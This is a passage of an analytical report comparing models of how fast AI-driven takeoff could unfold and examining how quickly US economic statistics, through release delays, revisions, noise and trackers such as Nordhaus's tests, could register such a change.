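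In its second-quarter update for 2026, the AI Futures Project began to simulate the training run that a company needs before it can use a software improvement. This made takeoff somewhat slower and very fast takeoffs less likely. Lifland's new settings for research taste have the opposite effect. He changed them after early results from another group suggested that AI's taste was improving faster than he had assumed. The project also clarified that its forecasts are for a world in which AI develops as fast as is technically feasible and no government or company decides to slow down.

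### Growth before full automation in GATE

GATE, a 2025 model from the research group Epoch AI, simulates economic output alongside automation. In the model, investment pays for chips, chips and better software let AI do more tasks, and the additional output pays for more chips. The AI Futures Project reports that, with median settings, AI can do every task in 2034. Output growth rises well before then.

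It rises early because people can move to the tasks that AI can't do yet. How much this helps depends on σ, which measures how easily extra work on one task makes up for less work on another. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gives a formula for the most that a fixed number of people could produce with unlimited AI labor on the automated tasks. Compared with people working alone, output can rise at most by a factor of

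**(1 − automated share)^(−1/(1−σ))**

Tadepalli applies it to AI research, but the same reasoning holds for an economy made up of tasks. If σ is zero, the economy needs all tasks in fixed proportions, and automating 10% of them can raise output by at most 11%. With GATE's σ of 0.61, the maximum is 31%. At the same σ, automating 30% of tasks can raise output by as much as 150%, rather than the 43% calculated earlier. Real gains would be smaller because AI labor would not be unlimited, but growth can look strange while the economy is still far from full automation.

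This makes a warning from statistics more likely, provided that employers promptly hand the tasks over to AI. But AI may become very good at AI research without becoming equally good at the rest of the economy's work. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) therefore separates "narrow" abilities, which improve algorithms, from "broad" ones, which raise output. The research loop needs only the narrow kind. AI companies can quickly check whether a new algorithm works, but many other jobs have no such clear test, so algorithmic progress could accelerate while output growth stayed the same. Davidson's model and GATE are also poor guides to what happens after AI has taken over all of AI research. The AI Futures Project points out that neither Davidson nor Epoch claims that their model describes this period well.

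### Why takeoff could be slower

AI researchers need computing power for their experiments as well as to run themselves. In 2025, Whitfill and Cheryl Wu examined whether this need would prevent a software intelligence explosion. If a small experiment is enough to tell whether an idea works, more AI researchers can test more ideas on the same chips. But some ideas work only at large scale. Suppose a useful test always takes 1% of the computing power of the largest training run. A company could then run at most a hundred tests with the computing power of that training run, however many AI researchers it had. More efficient software wouldn't raise that number, because it would reduce the computing power needed for tests and training runs by the same proportion.

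Chan and colleagues conclude from Whitfill and Wu's limited data that a software intelligence explosion is impossible if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Nobody knows whether they have to, but researchers already extrapolate from very small experiments to large systems, and more research might improve the extrapolation. Cunningham and colleagues call the evidence on how well labor can replace computing power inconclusive. Forethought's model falls in between, with extra labor always helping but by less and less. In that model, a 900-fold increase in labor yields a median speed-up of only eight times.

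Tasks that resist automation could also slow research down. In Tadepalli's formula, if AI can do half of the tasks and σ is 0.61, unlimited AI labor makes research at most about six times as productive. If σ is zero, it can only double productivity. An explosion therefore requires AI to keep taking over the remaining tasks quickly enough. AI must also keep using less computing power per task, because otherwise the same amount of computing power has to be spread over more and more tasks.

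Tadepalli expresses each requirement as a return that has to exceed 1. The estimated return is 3.45 for taking over tasks but only 1.07 for efficiency. Both requirements held in 49% of simulations, but Tadepalli warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion, since the inputs are a spread of noisy published estimates. A more informative result is that efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of simulations. Published estimates of how fast AI becomes more efficient differ by a factor of ten, and this input accounts for 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion happens.

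AI research could also accelerate for a while and then stall. Cunningham and colleagues imagine a training process with two parts, of which AI can improve only one. As that part becomes very efficient, nearly all of the remaining cost comes from the other, so further improvements hardly reduce the total. Some parts also have little room to improve. Software already running at 50% of its maximum efficiency can only become twice as efficient. By their rough estimate, the whole feedback loop was still too weak to sustain itself in September 2026, though it was getting stronger.

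Ord's argument concerns generation time, which is the time from one AI system to the better one it helps to build. The equations above treat improvement as continuous, as if every new idea instantly made all the AI researchers better. In reality, a company has to design, train and test a new system before using it, and training runs can take three months or more. Yet in the 17-month calculation, each doubling of software quality from the third onwards takes less than three months, and the ninth takes about two weeks.

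If the same growth equation holds, but each generation takes three months to build and contributes to research only once it is finished, the pace of progress takes about 27 months to rise tenfold instead of 17. With six months per generation, it takes about three years.

Ord proves that with a fixed generation time, capability can't become infinite in finite time, however much each generation improves on the last. For that to happen, generation times would have to shrink towards zero quickly enough, for example by halving with each generation. Ord thinks this highly unlikely. Some improvement loops take only seconds, such as an AI system rewriting the software tools around it, but they improve a small part of the process and probably soon stop producing gains. He finds it plausible that progress would accelerate as AI replaced slower human work, settle at a very fast but steady growth rate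 once generation times stopped falling, and finally level off.

This removes the infinities but doesn't guarantee a slow takeoff. Progress can still accelerate with a fixed generation time if each generation is a bigger improvement than the last. In the three-month example, the last generation before the tenfold mark is about three and a half times as good as its predecessor. People would see fewer, larger jumps, which might be harder to react to than a smooth rise.

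### Which assumptions drive the spread

| Model | Clock starts | Clock stops | What drives progress | Main parameters | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson (2023) | AI could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks | AI could do all of them | Automated research on software and chips | Effective compute needed to get from 20% to 100% | 10% under 3 months, 25% under 1 year, 50% under 3 years, 80% under 10 years |
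| Forethought (2025) | AI does all AI research | One year later | Software alone | Immediate speed-up, r, distance to limits | 60% chance of at least 3 years' progress, 20% of at least 10 |
| GATE (2025) | Present-day AI | AI can do every task | Automation, investment and output together | Compute needed for full automation, σ | Full automation in 2034 at median settings |
| AI Futures Project (December 2025, Lifland's estimates) | AI does all coding at a leading company | Superintelligence | Coding, research taste and growing compute | How fast taste improves and ideas get harder to find | 30% under 1 year, 60% under 3 years |
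| Chan and colleagues (2026) | AI does all AI research | Software progress is ten times as fast as today | Software alone | λ, β, length of the first doubling | About 17 months |

Part of the spread arises because the estimates start from different points. Davidson's starts while people still do most AI research, whereas the 17-month estimate starts once AI does all of it. If AI took two years to go from automating 20% of cognitive tasks to automating all AI research, and the 17-month estimate applied from then on, takeoff measured from Davidson's starting point would last nearly three and a half years. Economic change could begin during those two years, so a model that starts at full automation of AI research leaves out the period when statistics have the best chance of giving warning.

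The models also differ in how fast software improves on the first day of full automation. Chan and colleagues start at today's pace, although they estimate that one leading company could run the equivalent of millions of top researchers. If these researchers made software progress eight times as fast from the start, as in Forethought's median case, the nine doublings would take about two months. Experiments that need a lot of computing power would slow progress and move the estimate back towards 17 months or beyond.

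After that, the result depends mostly on whether and for how long r stays above 1, so the range of outcomes is lopsided. If r is well above 1, most of takeoff happens within a year or two. If it is below 1, software progress fades, and further AI progress depends on more chips, which take years of investment and construction. This slower path would probably show up in investment and output along the way. Models that hold computing power constant leave out the slower path, while the AI Futures Project's model includes the growing supply of chips but not the boom that might pay for it.

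None of the estimates in the table allows for people deliberately slowing down. Forethought explicitly assumes that nobody pauses to understand new systems, make them safe or check legal risks. Such pauses would lengthen the generation time, as training runs do. In the example above, if a developer needed three months to build each generation, testing each one for another three months before letting it do research would delay the tenfold pace by about nine months.

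## When official statistics are published and how far they are revised

If takeoff lasts only a year or two, a delay of a few months in the data can take up much of the warning time. The United States publishes its main economic figures quickly, but the first figures are rough estimates that statistical agencies revise for years. A forecaster has to choose between using an early figure that may be wrong and waiting for a better one.

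### Release dates

The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) publishes three estimates of each quarter's GDP: an "advance" estimate about one month after the quarter ends, a second estimate after two months and a third after three (Fixler, de Francisco and Schaaf, *Revisions to Gross Domestic Product, Gross Domestic Income, and Their Major Components*, 2024). Every September, BEA also revises several years of data. The latest of these annual updates covered every quarter from early 2021 to early 2026 (BEA, *Preview of the 2026 Annual Update of the National Economic Accounts*, 2026). About every five years, a comprehensive update goes further back and also changes definitions.

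The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) has three main sources on employment. Its monthly payroll survey asks employers how many people they have on their payrolls. The survey covers about 119,000 businesses and government agencies, according to American Action Forum's *Revisions Published With (Thankfully) Little Fanfare* (2026). The BLS calculates the unemployment rate from the household survey, which asks people whether they have a job or are looking for one. The Quarterly Census of Employment and Wages counts jobs from the unemployment insurance records that nearly all employers have to file. It is the most complete of the three but takes by far the longest to be published.

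| Statistic | Period covered | First release | Scheduled revisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP | Quarter | About 30 days after the quarter | One and two months later, then every September for several years |
| Labor productivity | Quarter | Within 40 days | About 30 days later, again 60 days after that, then whenever GDP or hours change |
| Total factor productivity | Year | 78 days after the end of 2025 | Usually within a year, then with later GDP updates |
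| Monthly payrolls | Pay period that includes the 12th | Usually the first Friday of the next month | In each of the next two months, then in one or two February benchmarks |
| Household survey | Usually the week that includes the 12th | Same day as payrolls | Seasonal adjustment only |
| Quarterly census of employment | Quarter | About five months after the quarter | Small corrections in later releases |

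The United Kingdom's Office for National Statistics publishes its first estimate of quarterly GDP about six weeks after the quarter ends, slightly later than BEA. It also publishes a monthly GDP figure, which BEA does not.

World output figures come much later because the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund have to add up national accounts, which some countries take many months to produce. A reasonably complete total for one year is available only around the middle of the next. Christiano's test for a slow takeoff uses world output, so statisticians could confirm a four-year doubling only about six months after it ended.

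### Why the first estimates are provisional

BEA publishes its advance estimate before much of the quarter's data has arrived, and fills the gaps by projecting recent trends. It used to project trade and inventories for the third month of every quarter, until the Census Bureau began supplying early figures for both in 2015 and 2016. Fixler and colleagues found that the average revision to export growth between the first and second estimates fell from 1.69 percentage points in the five years before 2015 to 0.42 in the five years starting in 2015, so faster data collection can help. But the quarterly survey of service companies still arrives too late for the advance estimate, and much of AI's early effect on output would probably be in services.

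Other gaps last for years. The September 2026 update was the first to include tax returns for 2023, and returns for 2024 were not ready. The Census Bureau had merged several annual business surveys into one, and the detailed results for 2023 came too late for the 2025 update. Until such data arrive, BEA relies on less complete monthly and quarterly sources.

BLS publishes its first estimate of payroll jobs before all the employers in its sample have replied, then revises it over the next two months as it adds late replies and recalculates the seasonal adjustment. On December 4, 2026, it cut September's job growth from 60,000 to 3,000 and October's from 165,000 to 144,000, according to Money Tracker Daily's *Jobs Report* (2026). In the same release, BLS estimated that employers had cut 6,000 jobs in November. Economists had expected a gain of 90,000, according to PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls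 as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026).

Seasonal adjustment removes swings that happen every year. Shops take on extra staff before Christmas and let them go in January, so BLS estimates the usual swing from past years and takes it out. If AI systems began to answer customers' questions and shops hired fewer extra staff, the adjusted figures would show job losses in November and job gains in January. After a few years, BLS's estimate of the usual swing would shrink, and BLS would revise the earlier figures to match.

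The payroll survey also misses new businesses at first, because BLS can't survey a company until it knows the company exists. A business that has closed can also look like one that hasn't replied. BLS therefore uses a model based on past records to estimate the net change in jobs from businesses opening and closing. It re-estimates the model when it checks the payroll figures against the quarterly census.

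If the economy departed from its past pattern, late replies would probably cause the least trouble, because they are real data for the month. BEA's trend projections would be wrong immediately, but actual data would replace many of them within a month or two. The model of business births and deaths would probably distort the payroll figures the longest, because late replies don't correct it. Suppose AI let a founder run a business alone that once would have needed five employees. The model would keep adding the jobs that such start-ups used to create, and hiring would look healthy until BLS compared its estimates with the tax records.

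### The size of revisions to GDP and productivity

Nobody can observe the true value of GDP, so BEA judges its early estimates by how much they differ from its latest ones. From 1999 to 2022, the advance estimate of real GDP growth differed from the latest estimate by an average of 1.21 percentage points in either direction. These rates are annualized, meaning they show how much GDP would grow in a year if the quarter's pace continued, so the average error in the quarter's output is about 0.3%. The upward and downward revisions cancelled out almost exactly.

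The third estimate, published two months after the advance one, was hardly better, with an average revision of 1.19 points. Most of the improvement comes from the annual updates, so a forecaster gains little accuracy by waiting for the third estimate.

Fixler and colleagues consider the early estimates reliable because revisions seldom change the overall picture. For example, the advance estimate correctly showed whether nominal GDP, which is not adjusted for inflation, was rising or falling 97% of the time. This is a fairly easy test because nominal GDP rarely falls. Knowing the direction is also little help in judging whether AI has added one percentage point to growth. Revisions are much larger for investment in equipment and intellectual property, which includes computers and software. The advance estimate of real growth in this investment was off by 4.72 percentage points on average.

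Errors in either output or hours can distort the labor productivity figures. In *How large are long-term revisions to estimates of U.S. labor productivity growth?*, Glaser, Meyer and colleagues (2024) compared the first estimates for 2000 to 2015 with the estimates five years later. The average difference was 1.64 percentage points, which is large for a series that grows by about 2% a year. Revisions to hours became small after two years, and revisions to output after about five. The productivity measure also excludes government and most nonprofits, whose output BEA revises less, so errors in the remaining sectors have more weight.

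Glaser and colleagues found that early revisions mainly replace projections with data, while later ones come mostly from new methods, sources and definitions. Some later revisions therefore don't correct a mistake, and a figure published five years after the original may measure something slightly different.

The productivity figures for the winter of 2025–26 show how much revisions can matter. In the March 2026 edition of *Productivity and Costs* (2026), BLS estimated that productivity grew at an annual rate of 2.8% in the fourth quarter of 2025. It cut this to 1.8% later that month, as RTTNews reported in *U.S. Labor Productivity Jumps Much Less Than Previously Estimated In Q4* (2026). In June, it lowered its estimate for the first quarter of 2026 from 0.8% to 0.3%, according to Quartz (2026). By November, after BEA's annual update, the figures were 1.2% for the fourth quarter and 1.4%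 for the first. The revisions turned a sharp slowdown between the two quarters into a slight acceleration. Anyone looking for AI's effect in these numbers could have reached a different conclusion in March, June and November.

The November edition of BLS's *Productivity and Costs* (2026) put productivity growth in the third quarter of 2026 at 3.6%. In the past, the third estimate has been between 1.1 percentage points lower and 1.4 points higher than the first about 80% of the time. For this quarter, that range would run from 2.5% to 5.0%, and annual updates could revise the figure further. The next estimate is due on December 8.

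Annual figures are revised less. In the same release, BLS raised its estimate of productivity growth for 2025 from 2.1% to 2.3%, and for 2024 from 3.0% to 3.2%. BLS's *Revised total factor productivity 2024* (2025) raised the estimate of total factor productivity growth in private business in 2024 from 1.3% to 1.5%, nine months after the first release. BLS's *Total Factor Productivity* (2026) divides capital into 90 types of asset for earlier years but only six for the latest one. All business equipment is in one of those six, so the first estimate of total factor productivity can't treat a rapid build-up of AI chips separately from purchases of trucks. Some figures for individual industries take even longer. BLS didn't publish 2023 figures for detailed manufacturing industries until June 2026.

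### Payroll benchmarks in 2025 and 2026

Each year, BLS compares its March payroll estimate with the nearly complete count from the tax records. It publishes a preliminary result in late summer and puts the final one, the benchmark revision, into the official series the following February.

The revision for March 2025 was unusually large. In September 2025, BLS's *Current Employment Statistics Preliminary Benchmark (National)* (2025) estimated that the monthly survey had overcounted jobs by 911,000. BLS's *CES Benchmark Announcement* (2026) put the final figure at 862,000, or 0.5% of all jobs. Over the previous ten years, revisions up or down had averaged 0.2% in size, and the largest was 0.3%.

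The survey overstated job growth in the twelve months to March 2025 by 862,000 jobs. That averages about 72,000 a month, nearly as much as the 90,000 jobs that economists expected the economy to add in November 2026. The official series did not include the correction until February 2026, almost two years after the first of those months. The March 2024 revision was also large, at minus 598,000 (Sheehan, 2026, *March 2026 preliminary benchmark revision for US payrolls -79,000*).

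The preliminary revision for March 2026 is only minus 79,000 jobs, or 0.1%, and the final figure is due in February 2027. Errors in individual industries are larger but partly cancel out in the total. BLS's *Current Employment Statistics Preliminary Benchmark (National)* (2026) shows that the survey counted about 155,000 too many jobs in retail, an error of 1%, and 87,000 too few in the information sector, an error of 3%. The information sector includes software publishers and data processing companies, so it is one of the first places an analyst might look for job losses from AI.

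### The shutdown of autumn 2025

The US government shut down from October 1 to November 12, 2025, because Congress had not approved its funding. The September jobs report, due on October 3, came out on November 20, although BLS had already collected the household data. BLS cancelled the October report. It published October's payroll figures with November's on December 16, but never collected household data for October, so the United States has no unemployment rate for that month.

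BLS's *Revised news release dates following the 2025 lapse in appropriations* lists many other changes. Productivity figures for the third quarter moved back nine weeks, from November 6 to January 8. The quarterly census for the second quarter was only 16 days late. BLS could not collect most October consumer prices later, and it published no overall price index for that month. BEA therefore had to estimate the missing prices to calculate real GDP for the fourth quarter.

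BEA also cancelled its advance GDP estimate for the third quarter, due on October 30. It published an initial estimate in December and made two estimates for the quarter instead of the usual three (Treasury & Risk, 2026). The effects lasted into the spring, when BEA published its third estimate for the fourth quarter on April 9, 2026, about two weeks late. By then it had cut its estimate of that quarter's growth from 1.4% to 0.5%.

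The quality of the household survey was lower at first when it resumed. Only 64.0% of households responded in November 2025, the lowest rate on record, compared with an average of 68.4% over the previous twelve months. Interviewers also had twice as many new households to visit as usual. According to BLS's *2025 federal government shutdown impact on the Current Population Survey*, the unemployment rate had to change by 0.26 percentage points for the change to be statistically significant, up from 0.21 in September. This was partly because BLS had no October data and had to compare November with September.

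BLS collected the December data normally and published them on schedule. It postponed the annual update of the survey's population figures by a month, to March 2026. By July 2026, BEA was again publishing its advance GDP estimate about a month after the quarter ended.

### A change that begins on January 1, 2027

Suppose AI starts to affect output and employment on January 1, 2027. BEA's next GDP release, on January 28, will cover the last quarter of 2026. If the agencies keep to their usual calendars, these are the dates when each statistic would first include the change and when it would be more or less settled.

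| Statistic | First includes the change | More or less settled |
|---|---|---|
| Household survey | February 5, 2027 | The same day, apart from seasonal adjustment |
| Monthly payrolls | February 5, 2027 | February 2028, after the March 2027 benchmark |
| GDP | Late April 2027 | September 2030, when BEA would add tax returns for 2027 |
| Labor productivity | Early May 2027 | About 2032, five years after the first estimate |
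| Quarterly census of employment | Early September 2027 | During 2028 |
| Total factor productivity | March 2028 | About 2032, since it uses the same output data |

The first GDP figure would show only part of a change in growth. Suppose growth rises from 2% a year to 4% on January 1 and stays there. Quarterly GDP growth is the change in average output from one quarter to the next. By the end of March, output is about 0.5% higher than it would otherwise have been, but its average over the quarter is only 0.25% higher. That adds one percentage point to the annualized growth rate, so BEA would report about 3% in late April even if its data were perfect. The added point is smaller than the average revision of 1.21 percentage points. The full 4% would first appear in the second-quarter estimate in late July, almost seven months after the change began.

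The payroll benchmark could also misdate the change. BLS measures the survey's error in March and spreads it evenly over the preceding year. Suppose AI leads employers to cut 240,000 jobs between January and March 2027, and the monthly survey misses all of them. In February 2028, BLS would lower its March 2027 figure by 240,000, phasing in the correction by 20,000 a month from April 2026. The revised figure for December 2026 would be 180,000 jobs lower than the original, so three quarters of the losses would seem to have happened before AI had any effect. The quarterly census counts jobs separately for each month, so an analyst could still use it to find the right date.

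## How long it takes to tell a change in trend from noise

Even if agencies published perfect figures on the day each quarter ended, a forecaster would have to wait before concluding that growth had changed permanently, because a small rise in the trend is hard to distinguish from the usual swings between quarters. For a rise of one percentage point, the wait can exceed ten years, which is much longer than the publishing delays.

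### One strong quarter

Labor productivity can jump whenever output and hours worked change at different speeds. In the second quarter of 2020, output collapsed, but productivity grew at an annual rate of 17.3% because employers cut hours even faster, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Before annualizing, the increase was only 4.1%. The bureau counted 43 quarters between 1947 and 2023 in which productivity grew at a rate of 6% or more, about one quarter in seven.

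The Bureau of Labor Statistics' quarterly growth rates for 1990 to 2019 have a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points, so a quarter's rate is typically about that far from the average. If the trend stayed at its long-run 2.1% and quarterly rates kept varying this much, about one quarter in four would show growth of 4% or more.

Two strong quarters in a row are better evidence, but they can mislead too. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026), productivity grew at rates of 4.2% and 5.2% in the middle of 2025, then at 1.6%, 0.8% and 1.4% in the next three quarters. If the trend had not changed, a pair that strong would still occur about one time in eleven. The bureau's smoother series, which measures growth over the same quarter a year earlier, stayed between 2.1% and 2.9% throughout.

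### How many quarters it takes

Averaging growth over several quarters reduces the noise. If *s* is the standard deviation of a single quarter's growth, the average of *n* quarters has a standard deviation of *s* ÷ √*n*, so averaging over four quarters halves it. A forecaster can then set a threshold for average growth and issue a warning when the average exceeds it.

A higher bar gives fewer false alarms. To keep them to 5% when nothing has changed, the bar has to be 1.64 standard deviations above the old trend. A real rise of *d* points also has to clear the bar most of the time. To miss it only 20% of the time, the new trend has to be another 0.84 standard deviations above the bar. Writing *z*₁ for the 1.64 and *z*₂ for the 0.84, the rise has to equal (*z*₁ + *z*₂) × *s* ÷ √*n*, which gives

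**n = ((z₁ + z₂) × s ÷ d)²**

With *s* at 2.7 points, a one-point rise takes (2.49 × 2.7 ÷ 1)², or about 45 quarters, to detect. A rise three times as large takes a ninth as long, because *d* is squared. The time also depends on *s*, which was only 1.9 points in the 2010s. *Tracking Productivity in Real Time* (Kahn and Rich, 2006) puts it at nearly 4 points for the whole period from 1947 to 2006.

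| Rise in annual growth | Quarters needed, s = 1.9 | Quarters needed, s = 2.7 | Quarters needed, s = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 22 | 45 | 99 |
| 1.5 points | 10 | 20 | 44 |
| 2 points | 6 | 11 | 25 |
| 3 points | 2 to 3 | 5 | 11 |
| 10 points | Less than 1 | Less than 1 | 1 |

These numbers understate the wait for small changes. The formula assumes the forecaster knows the old trend exactly, but in practice the forecaster has to estimate it from noisy past data. With thirty years of earlier data, the wait for a one-point rise grows from 45 quarters to about 72. With ten years, no wait would be long enough to reach the same error rates. A three-point rise still takes five or six quarters to detect with either amount of data.

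Forecasters also test the data repeatedly, which raises the risk of a false alarm. Someone who tests each new quarter on its own, with a 5% risk of a false alarm each time, has a 64% chance of at least one within five years. Reducing that chance requires a stricter threshold for each test, so a real change in trend takes longer to detect.

AI's effect on growth would probably build up over time. Suppose it adds a quarter of a percentage point to annual growth in the first year and the contribution doubles every year after that. A forecaster who tests each year's average can reliably detect a rise of about 3.4 points. In the first few years, when a warning would leave the most time to respond, the increase looks much like ordinary variation. In the fourth year the contribution is two points, and the test has slightly less than an even chance of detecting it. In the fifth year it is four points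 and detection is very likely, but growth would rise by another four points the year after.

### The slowdown of the 1970s and the acceleration of the 1990s

The trend of US productivity growth has shifted by about 1.5 percentage points twice since the Second World War. Growth was close to 3% a year until 1973, about 1.5% until the mid-1990s and then close to 3% again for roughly a decade. Under the formula, a shift of this size takes 20 quarters, or five years, to tell from noise.

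Economists did take about that long. *Learning and Shifts in Long-Run Productivity Growth* (Edge, Laubach and Williams, 2004) collects the estimates that official bodies and forecasters published at the time. The White House's Council of Economic Advisers put trend productivity growth for the whole economy at 2.8% in 1970, then lowered it to 2.4% in 1974, 2.1% in 1977 and 1.5% in 1979. It took about six years to recognize the full slowdown. The economist George Perry was still very optimistic about the trend in 1977.

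The acceleration of the 1990s went unrecognized for several years as well, and then estimates rose quickly.

| Early in | Congressional Budget Office | Council of Economic Advisers | Survey of Professional Forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 1.3% | 1.2% | 1.6% |
| 1997 | 1.2% | 1.2% | 1.4% |
| 1999 | 1.8% | 1.3% | 1.7% |
| 2000 | 2.3% | 2.0% | 2.4% |
| 2001 | 2.7% | 2.3% | 2.5% |

None of the three estimates was higher in 1997 than in 1995, although the acceleration had probably begun by then. Large data revisions in the late 1990s also affected the estimates, so economists were partly waiting for the agencies to correct earlier data.

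Even in hindsight, it isn't completely certain that the trend changed. Edge and colleagues tested the annual figures from 1948 to 2003 for a single break. If the trend had never changed, the test would still have given a result as strong as theirs about one time in ten. The evidence was much stronger for a slightly broader measure that includes farming, where such a result would have occurred about one time in a hundred.

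A simple rule reproduces the forecasts of both periods very well:

**new estimate = old estimate + 0.115 × (latest year's growth − old estimate)**

Each year, forecasters moved their estimate of the trend by about 11.5% of the surprise in the latest figure. If the trend rises by 1.5 points, an estimate updated this way rises by only about 0.17 points in the first year and takes nearly six years to reflect half of the change. The 11.5% is uncertain. At 22%, the highest value that Edge and colleagues considered, the estimate takes about three years to reflect half of the change.

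The rule works well when real shifts are small compared with the noise. It would badly underestimate an explosion in growth, because it adds only 1.15 points to the estimated trend in the first year after a ten-point jump. Forecasters would surely abandon it if they saw growth of 12%. But if growth first rose to 4%, forecasters used to decades of steady growth would be inclined to treat most of the rise as temporary.

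Better methods can detect a change in trend sooner. The conference paper *Tracking the new economy* found that productivity data alone were not enough to establish a change, so it added consumer spending and workers' pay. Both should grow in line with productivity over the long run, but they have different short-term swings. Kahn and Rich applied the same idea to the data available each August from 1993 onwards. In their model, trend growth is either high, at 2.9%, or low, at 1.3%, and they estimate the probability of each. The model would have detected the acceleration within two years.

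This is a big improvement on five years, but Kahn and Rich already knew when they built the model that growth had switched between a high rate and a low one. Transformative AI would bring a growth rate different from both. AI could also break the link between productivity and pay if more of the additional income went to the owners of machines.

A later data revision gives further reason for caution. In the second half of 2005, weak pay figures led the model to signal a return to low productivity growth. The signal disappeared after the government revised pay upwards, and in November 2006 Kahn and Rich concluded that the trend was still strong. But the signal may have been right, because in the Bureau of Labor Statistics series as it stood in 2021, productivity growth averaged 1.7% from 2005 to 2007 and about 1.0% in the 2010s.

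### Nordhaus's tests for an economic singularity

Another way to deal with the noise is to look for changes that should accompany or precede explosive growth. The economist William Nordhaus tried this in a 2021 paper. The 2017 draft, *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, defines the singularity as the time when economic growth passes 20% a year, a rate at which output doubles in about four years.

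The outcome in his model depends on whether computers and software can easily replace other inputs, especially labor. If they can't, the work that still needs people continues to limit the economy, and better computers eventually stop mattering much. If they can, businesses shift towards the input that improves fastest. Capital then receives a growing share of income, and growth keeps accelerating because machines can produce more machines. In one simulation, growth passes 20% when capital's share reaches about 80%.

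Nordhaus derived six tests from this and applied them to US data up to about 2015. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab kept three of them for its Transformation Tracker, which it launched in June 2026.

| Test | Nordhaus's result | Transformation Tracker, July 1, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Capital easily replaces labor | Ambiguous | Left out as too hard to measure |
| Productivity growth is rising | Negative | Neutral |
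| Capital's share of income is rising | Positive | Strong evidence |
| Capital is growing ever faster relative to output | Negative | Left out because it could move either way |
| Information capital is a rising share of all capital | Positive | Two mild, one strong |
| Official figures miss growing productivity gains | Negative | Left out for now as too hard to measure |

Both positive results were weak. Capital's share had risen by nearly half a percentage point a year since 2000, and at that rate it would not reach 80% until about 2100. Information capital would take more than a century to become dominant. Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near.

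Nordhaus calls these projections primitive. They extend a straight line through past data, which can't show an acceleration that hasn't started, so the projected dates are little evidence of whether one will come. A commenter in the forum discussion *Are we approaching the singularity* objected that the tests use a small amount of fairly short-term data and a very opinionated model of technological change. The positive results are also hard to interpret. Nordhaus admits that economists don't understand why capital's share has risen, and that some of the increase may come from housing or measurement errors.

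### The Transformation Tracker

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab follows twelve US series. Three measure growth in output, labor productivity and total factor productivity, and three measure the importance of computers, software and research in the capital stock. Others cover real interest rates, energy consumption, electricity generation and capital's share of income.

The remaining two series follow spending down the supply chain. When someone buys a computer, some of the money goes to the manufacturer's workers and owners, some to the chip supplier's, and so on. The tracker estimates the share of spending that ultimately goes to capital, for electronics and for whichever industry has the highest share. If the share reached 100%, machines would be making machines without human labor. Neither series has been rising.

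To rate a series, the lab fits a straight trend to the data up to 2019, usually starting in 1997, and measures how far the series tends to stray from it. It then simulates thousands of paths for the years after 2019, assuming the series stayed around the level the trend had reached in 2010. It compares the average of the latest year of real data with one-year averages from the simulations. A result at or above the 95th percentile counts as strong evidence of transformation, and one between the 80th and 95th as mild evidence. A result at or below the 20th percentile counts as contradictory evidence.

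In May, Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) rated two series as strong evidence of transformation, three as mild and seven as neutral. By July 1, 2026, the count was two strong, four mild and six neutral, because the real interest rate had moved from neutral to mild. The lab sees no decisive evidence of transformation overall.

Even if every series had stayed around its 2010 level, each would have a one in five chance of a positive rating, so about two or three of the twelve would be positive by chance at any time. Six are positive, but several of the series overlap, so they are not six independent pieces of evidence.

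The one-year average makes the tracker slower to respond to a large change. Suppose productivity growth rises by three points and stays there. After one quarter, the average contains one new quarter and three old ones, so it has risen by only 0.75 points. It takes a full year to reflect the whole increase. With a quarterly *s* of 2.7 points, the cutoff for strong evidence would be about 2.2 points above the center of the simulations. The average would typically reach that cutoff in the third quarter, or in the first quarter if growth rose by ten points.

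Without the averaging, the cutoff would be about 4.4 points, and a three-point rise would clear it in only three of every ten quarters. Averaging delays the response to an explosion by perhaps a quarter, but it gives the tracker a much better chance of catching a moderate rise. It doesn't help enough with a small rise, since a permanent one-point rise would fall short of even the mild cutoff, about 1.1 points, more than half the time. Those odds would never improve, because the tracker always averages over one year and the formula requires eleven.

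The two strong ratings, for capital's share of income and for software and research as a share of all private business capital, come largely from older trends. The lab describes each share as continuing its historical rise. Its method counts such a rise as evidence because it compares today's data with the 2010 level rather than with the trend extended to today. At the pace Nordhaus measured, capital's share would have risen by seven or eight percentage points between 2010 and 2026 without AI. The lab chose the 2010 level partly because it regards a persistent trend towards capital as evidence in itself. That is reasonable for judging how far the economy has moved, but a forecaster who wants to know whether something new has started should compare the data with the extended trend.

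AI is a more plausible cause of some of the mild ratings. Building data centers increases the share of computing equipment in the capital stock, and running them requires more electricity. But the equipment share began to recover around 2015, well before the current AI boom, and has only returned to its level of the early 2000s. Electricity generation has risen only slightly. Both series also measure inputs to AI, so they could rise a lot before the output and productivity series moved at all.

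## How quickly statistics registered the 2008 crisis and COVID-19

A slow rise in trend growth can stay hidden in the noise for years, but a large shock is easier to see. During the 2008 crisis, published US GDP figures showed growth for most of the year, while the country was in a severe recession. During COVID-19, weekly US claims for unemployment benefits showed the collapse about ten days after the first lockdown orders, but governments had mostly acted by then.

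### The first nine months of the 2008 recession

A committee of academic economists at the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a private organization, decides when US recessions begin and end. NBER's *Business Cycle Dating Committee Announcement December 1, 2008* (2008) placed the last peak of economic activity in December 2007, so the recession was almost a year old when the committee announced it.

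The table shows the latest BEA estimate of GDP growth available on each of nine dates. The last column gives the figure for the same quarter as of December 2025, from *Real Gross Domestic Product* in FRED, the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's database. All rates are annualized.

| Date | What had happened | Newest GDP estimate | Same quarter, 2025 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 30, 2008 | The Federal Reserve had helped to rescue the investment bank Bear Stearns in March | First quarter: +0.6% | −1.7% |
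| July 31 | The mortgage lender IndyMac had failed | Second quarter: +1.9% | +2.4% |
| August 28 | The recession was in its eighth month | Second quarter: +3.3% | +2.4% |
| September 26 | The investment bank Lehman Brothers had gone bankrupt on September 15 | Second quarter: +2.8% | +2.4% |
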